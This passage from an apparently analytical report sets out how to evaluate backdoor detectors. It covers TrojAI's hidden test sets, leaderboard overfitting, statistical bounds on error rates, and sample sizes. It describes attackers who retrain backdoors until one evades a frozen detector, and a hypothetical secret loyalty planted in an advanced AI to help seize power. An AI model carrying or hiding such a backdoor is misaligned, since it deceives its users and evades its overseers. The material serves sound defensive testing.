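Freezing the threshold before the test prevents developers from reporting a misleadingly low false positive rate. If they set it just above the highest score among 13 clean models, the false positive rate on those models is zero by construction. But a new clean model from the same source has a 1 in 14 chance of scoring higher than all 13, so the expected false positive rate on new models is about 7%.

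The developers shouldn't be able to see the test models either. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how TrojAI kept them hidden. Each team submitted its detector in a software container, and the testers ran it on models they had kept private. They then posted the score on a public leaderboard. The containers had no network connection, so they couldn't send information about the models back to the team.

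Teams can still learn something about a hidden test set from their scores. In TrojAI, they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and keep whatever raised their score. If the test set is small, a useless detector can score very well by chance after many submissions. If a team submits 100 detectors that only guess, the best will typically have a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on a test with six clean and six backdoored models, but only about 0.59 on a test with 144 of each.

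TrojAI kept a second hidden set to check whether teams were exploiting the leaderboard. Reese and colleagues compared scores on the published models and both hidden sets for the image round of February 2021. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden sets, so it generalized better. No team in the comparison scored much better on the first hidden set than on the second, which suggests that the teams weren't exploiting the leaderboard.

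TrojAI's hidden models were usually similar in every important way to models that developers had already seen. A test of coverage needs hidden models that differ from those in important ways.

### Attackers who know the defence

A detection rate measured on ordinary backdoors may not predict how well the detector works against an attacker who has a copy of it. If the detector misses 10% of backdoored models at random, an attacker who trains ten versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it, and can release that one.

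The testers should therefore give a separate team the frozen defence, a fixed budget and the same requirements for a working, normal-looking model. They should report how many attempts succeeded and the resources each one used. The developers of a defence shouldn't be its only attackers, because they have little reason to look for an attack that would undermine their own paper. HARVEY's developers, for example, tried adding decoy images but not poison that a model learns as slowly as clean data. If the developers later improve the defence, the separate team should attack the new version, as Forethought proposes for data filters.

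Trying to make a backdoor harder to detect can make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The backdoors against refusal then worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with about 39% without this constraint. Backdoors that made the tone negative still worked about 68% of the time. That average excludes Llama-3.1-8B, where the method destroyed the backdoor and roughly halved the model's scores on ordinary tests. The researchers measured only whether the backdoors worked and how much they damaged the model, so we don't know whether the ones that still worked would escape a detector.

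The next step is to repeat the test on quantised, pruned and fine-tuned versions of the models, since any of these changes can hide or activate a backdoor. This takes fairly little compute because most of the conversions need no new training. Scanning 2,900 models in four formats takes 11,600 scans, but the statistical sample size is still 2,900.

### How many clean models a test needs

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. To see how much this proves, suppose the true false positive rate is *p*. The chance of no false alarms on *n* independent clean models is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

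*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 13 models, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 20.6%. The scanner's true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out one false alarm for every five clean models.

The same formula gives the number of clean models needed to rule out other rates. The last two columns of the table apply each rate to 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. Both columns use the scanner's 87.8% detection rate on backdoors with a fixed reply (36 out of 41). At that rate, it would find about nine of the ten.

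| False positive rate | Clean models needed, with no false alarms | False alarms among 9,990 clean models | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | 2,098 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 29 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 47% |

If ten of an owner's 10,000 models are backdoored and a detector catches nine of them, a false positive rate of 1% means the owner has to investigate about 109 models to find those nine. Even at a rate of 0.1%, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. The rate of one backdoored model in a thousand is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

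A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If another detector had the same 1% false-alarm rate and 87.8% detection rate, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, requiring both to flag a model would leave about eight true alarms and one false one. But the errors are probably related, since some clean models were misclassified by at least half of TrojAI's teams. The testers should measure the two detectors together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

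A good detector can also fail a test that allows no errors. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5% meets the 1% claim, but has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 clean models. The testers could instead use 473 clean models and allow one false alarm, which supports the same claim. They have to choose the number in advance, because adding models until the result looks good would make the bound invalid.

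### How many backdoored models a test needs

A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models has a 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% chance of catching all of 29 independent ones. If a detector catches all 29, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 90%. Showing this in each of 100 cells takes 2,900 backdoored models. Testing each cell with four training methods makes 400 cells and takes 11,600 models.

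By this standard, existing tests are small. ToxScreen's roughly 800 models would fill 27 cells. Abad and colleagues tested three detectors on ten poisoned models, and catching all ten would show only that a detector's detection rate is above 74%.

The test takes a lot of computing time, but not an unreasonable amount for small models. Reese and colleagues put the training time for TrojAI's simpler models, such as image classifiers, at five to ten hours on one A100, a processor used in data centres. Training 2,900 of them on 100 such processors would take six to 12 days. Training a matched control for each would double the time but also provide 2,900 clean models, nearly enough to support a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same test would take far more computing for large language models.

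Even good detectors will fail some of these tests. A detector that catches 99% of backdoors in every cell has only a 75% chance of catching all 29 in a given cell, so it would fail in about 25 of the 100 cells. Testing 46 models per cell and allowing one miss supports the same 90% claim and raises the detector's chance of passing each cell to 92%, but it requires 4,600 models instead of 2,900.

A detector can also pass a cell by luck, which matters if the developers advertise only the cells it passed. If its true detection rate were 90% everywhere, it would pass the 29-model test in about five of the 100 cells. To keep the chance of any lucky pass below 5%, the testers would need 73 models per cell, or 7,300 in total, and the detector would have to catch every one.

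### Why repeated seeds count for less

These calculations assume that the results are independent. An easy way to reach 29 models is to train the same backdoor 29 times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for random choices such as the order of the training examples. But those models share the same trigger, data and settings, so a detector that finds one will probably find the others, and a detector that can't handle the trigger may miss them all.

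Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 of their Phi-4-mini models with four fine-tuning methods and three seeds for each. A standard approximation for grouped results gives the number of independent models they are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of models, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With *n* = 12 and *m* = 3, the answers are:

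| Correlation between seeds | Effective number of models | Detection rate shown if the scanner finds all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Above 78% |
| 0.5 | 6 | Above 61% |
| 1 | 4 | Above 47% |

The scanner found all 12 models, so its results can't be used to estimate the correlation. All 12 had the same trigger and the same planted reply, which makes them closer to a single example for a claim about triggers in general. Even the last row overstates the evidence for that claim.

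Repeating a test with different random seeds is still useful for showing how much a result varies by chance, as it did for many of the repairs that Abad and colleagues tested. But after a few repeats, the remaining computing time is better used on new triggers, new data and new base models. Models trained from random weights also tend to differ more from each other than repeated fine-tunes of one original do, and Reese and colleagues give this as a reason for training from scratch whenever they could.

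### Reporting the worst result

If a detector catches every backdoor in 99 cells and none in the hundredth, its overall detection rate is 99%, but an attacker who learns about the hundredth cell can get past it every time. A buyer who sees only the average won't know about this gap.

But the worst cell's measured detection rate can be lower than its true rate by chance. If the true rate were 95% in every cell, the worst of 100 cells would typically show five misses out of 29, a detection rate of 83%. The testers should train a new set of models for that cell and test it again before concluding that the detector is weaker there.

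A measure of consistency can't replace the full results. Abad and colleagues calculated how much the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence varied between datasets. It varied least for Trap and Replace, I-BAU and another defence called PDB. But the first two badly damaged the ImageNet models, and PDB failed completely on ImageNet.

Runs that fail also belong in the results. If a scanner finishes on only 20 of 29 backdoored models and flags all 20, it has found 69% of the 29, not 100%. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings, and other runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

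The test should also measure running time on clean models. Some defences took longer when there was no backdoor, possibly because they kept searching for one. In the example with 10,000 models, 99.9% are clean, so a scanner's speed on clean models determines almost all of the total scanning time.

### What a sample can cover

No test can include every possible backdoored model. For the image round of February 2021, Reese and colleagues calculated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million models. They analysed around 300, or 0.00003%. Training all 900 million at five hours each would take one processor more than 500,000 years.

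That tiny percentage can still be enough, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If the testers drew 299 of the 900 million at random and a detector judged all of them correctly, they could be 95% confident that its error rate across the whole collection was below 1%.

A 1% error rate across 900 million models means nine million errors, which could all involve the same kind of trigger. A random sample estimates the average error rate over the whole space, and that average can hide the weakest part, which is where an attacker would look. A test therefore needs separate results for each cell, although a cell can have weak spots of its own.

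TrojAI's 300 models weren't a simple random sample. Few had a high probability of fog or rain in their training pictures, for instance, so Reese and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about the effect of weather. The models with the most classes came from a separate experiment, which made it hard to tell how the number of classes affected detection. The testers suggest training extra models to fill such gaps.

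A small set of models can cover many combinations of settings. Ten settings with four values each allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, models. But there are only 45 pairs of settings, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each model contains 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen models can include all 720. Such a set is good for finding a failure that depends on two settings, such as a certain trigger in a certain architecture. It can miss a failure that depends on three, and one model per combination is far too few to estimate a detection rate.

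Sampling can't cover conditions that the testers left out. All 900 million models were image classifiers for artificial traffic signs, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a detector works on chat models. A new architecture or kind of trigger would also be outside the tested range, and the developers would have to test the defence again before claiming to cover it.

### Whether laboratory backdoors are realistic

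A larger test may only measure the wrong thing more precisely. In their post about ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues argue that models poisoned by cheap fine-tuning, as most laboratory models are, would be unlikely to reach production. They think a backdoor isn't worth defending against if it spoils the model's ordinary behaviour, as many of theirs do, because nobody would use the model.

The objection is strongest for a leading AI company. Forethought's main worry is an attacker who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and then uses its help to seize power. Such an attacker could spend heavily on hiding the backdoor, and the trigger might be a situation the model recognises rather than a word. An attack success rate is hard to define for this case because the harmful act might happen only once. Outsiders also can't easily judge how an attacker would get poisoned data into the training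 set, because large developers usually don't disclose what it contains.

Laboratory backdoors are more realistic for someone who downloads models from a public site. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a popular model and uploads the result under a similar name, which is close to what researchers do in the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues' argument also assumes that somebody checks a model before using it, which a hurried developer may not do.

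Hughes and colleagues still consider simple backdoors a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. Success is harder to interpret, because a detector may depend on flaws that a serious attacker would avoid, such as a general weakness to jailbreaks. Such a detector could pass all 100 cells and still miss a carefully made backdoor.

A partial answer is to add a few realistic cases, which take more work to make, to the thousands that are easy to make. One team could train several large models, planting backdoors in some of them early on and leaving the others clean so that the auditors can't succeed by always reporting a backdoor. After all the usual later training, the team would give the models to the auditors without saying which ones have backdoors or what the backdoors do. A dozen poisoned models would be too few for a good estimate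 of the detection rate, since even 12 successes out of 12 would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 78%. But a single miss would prove that a realistic backdoor can escape the audit, and the auditors could then study why they missed it.
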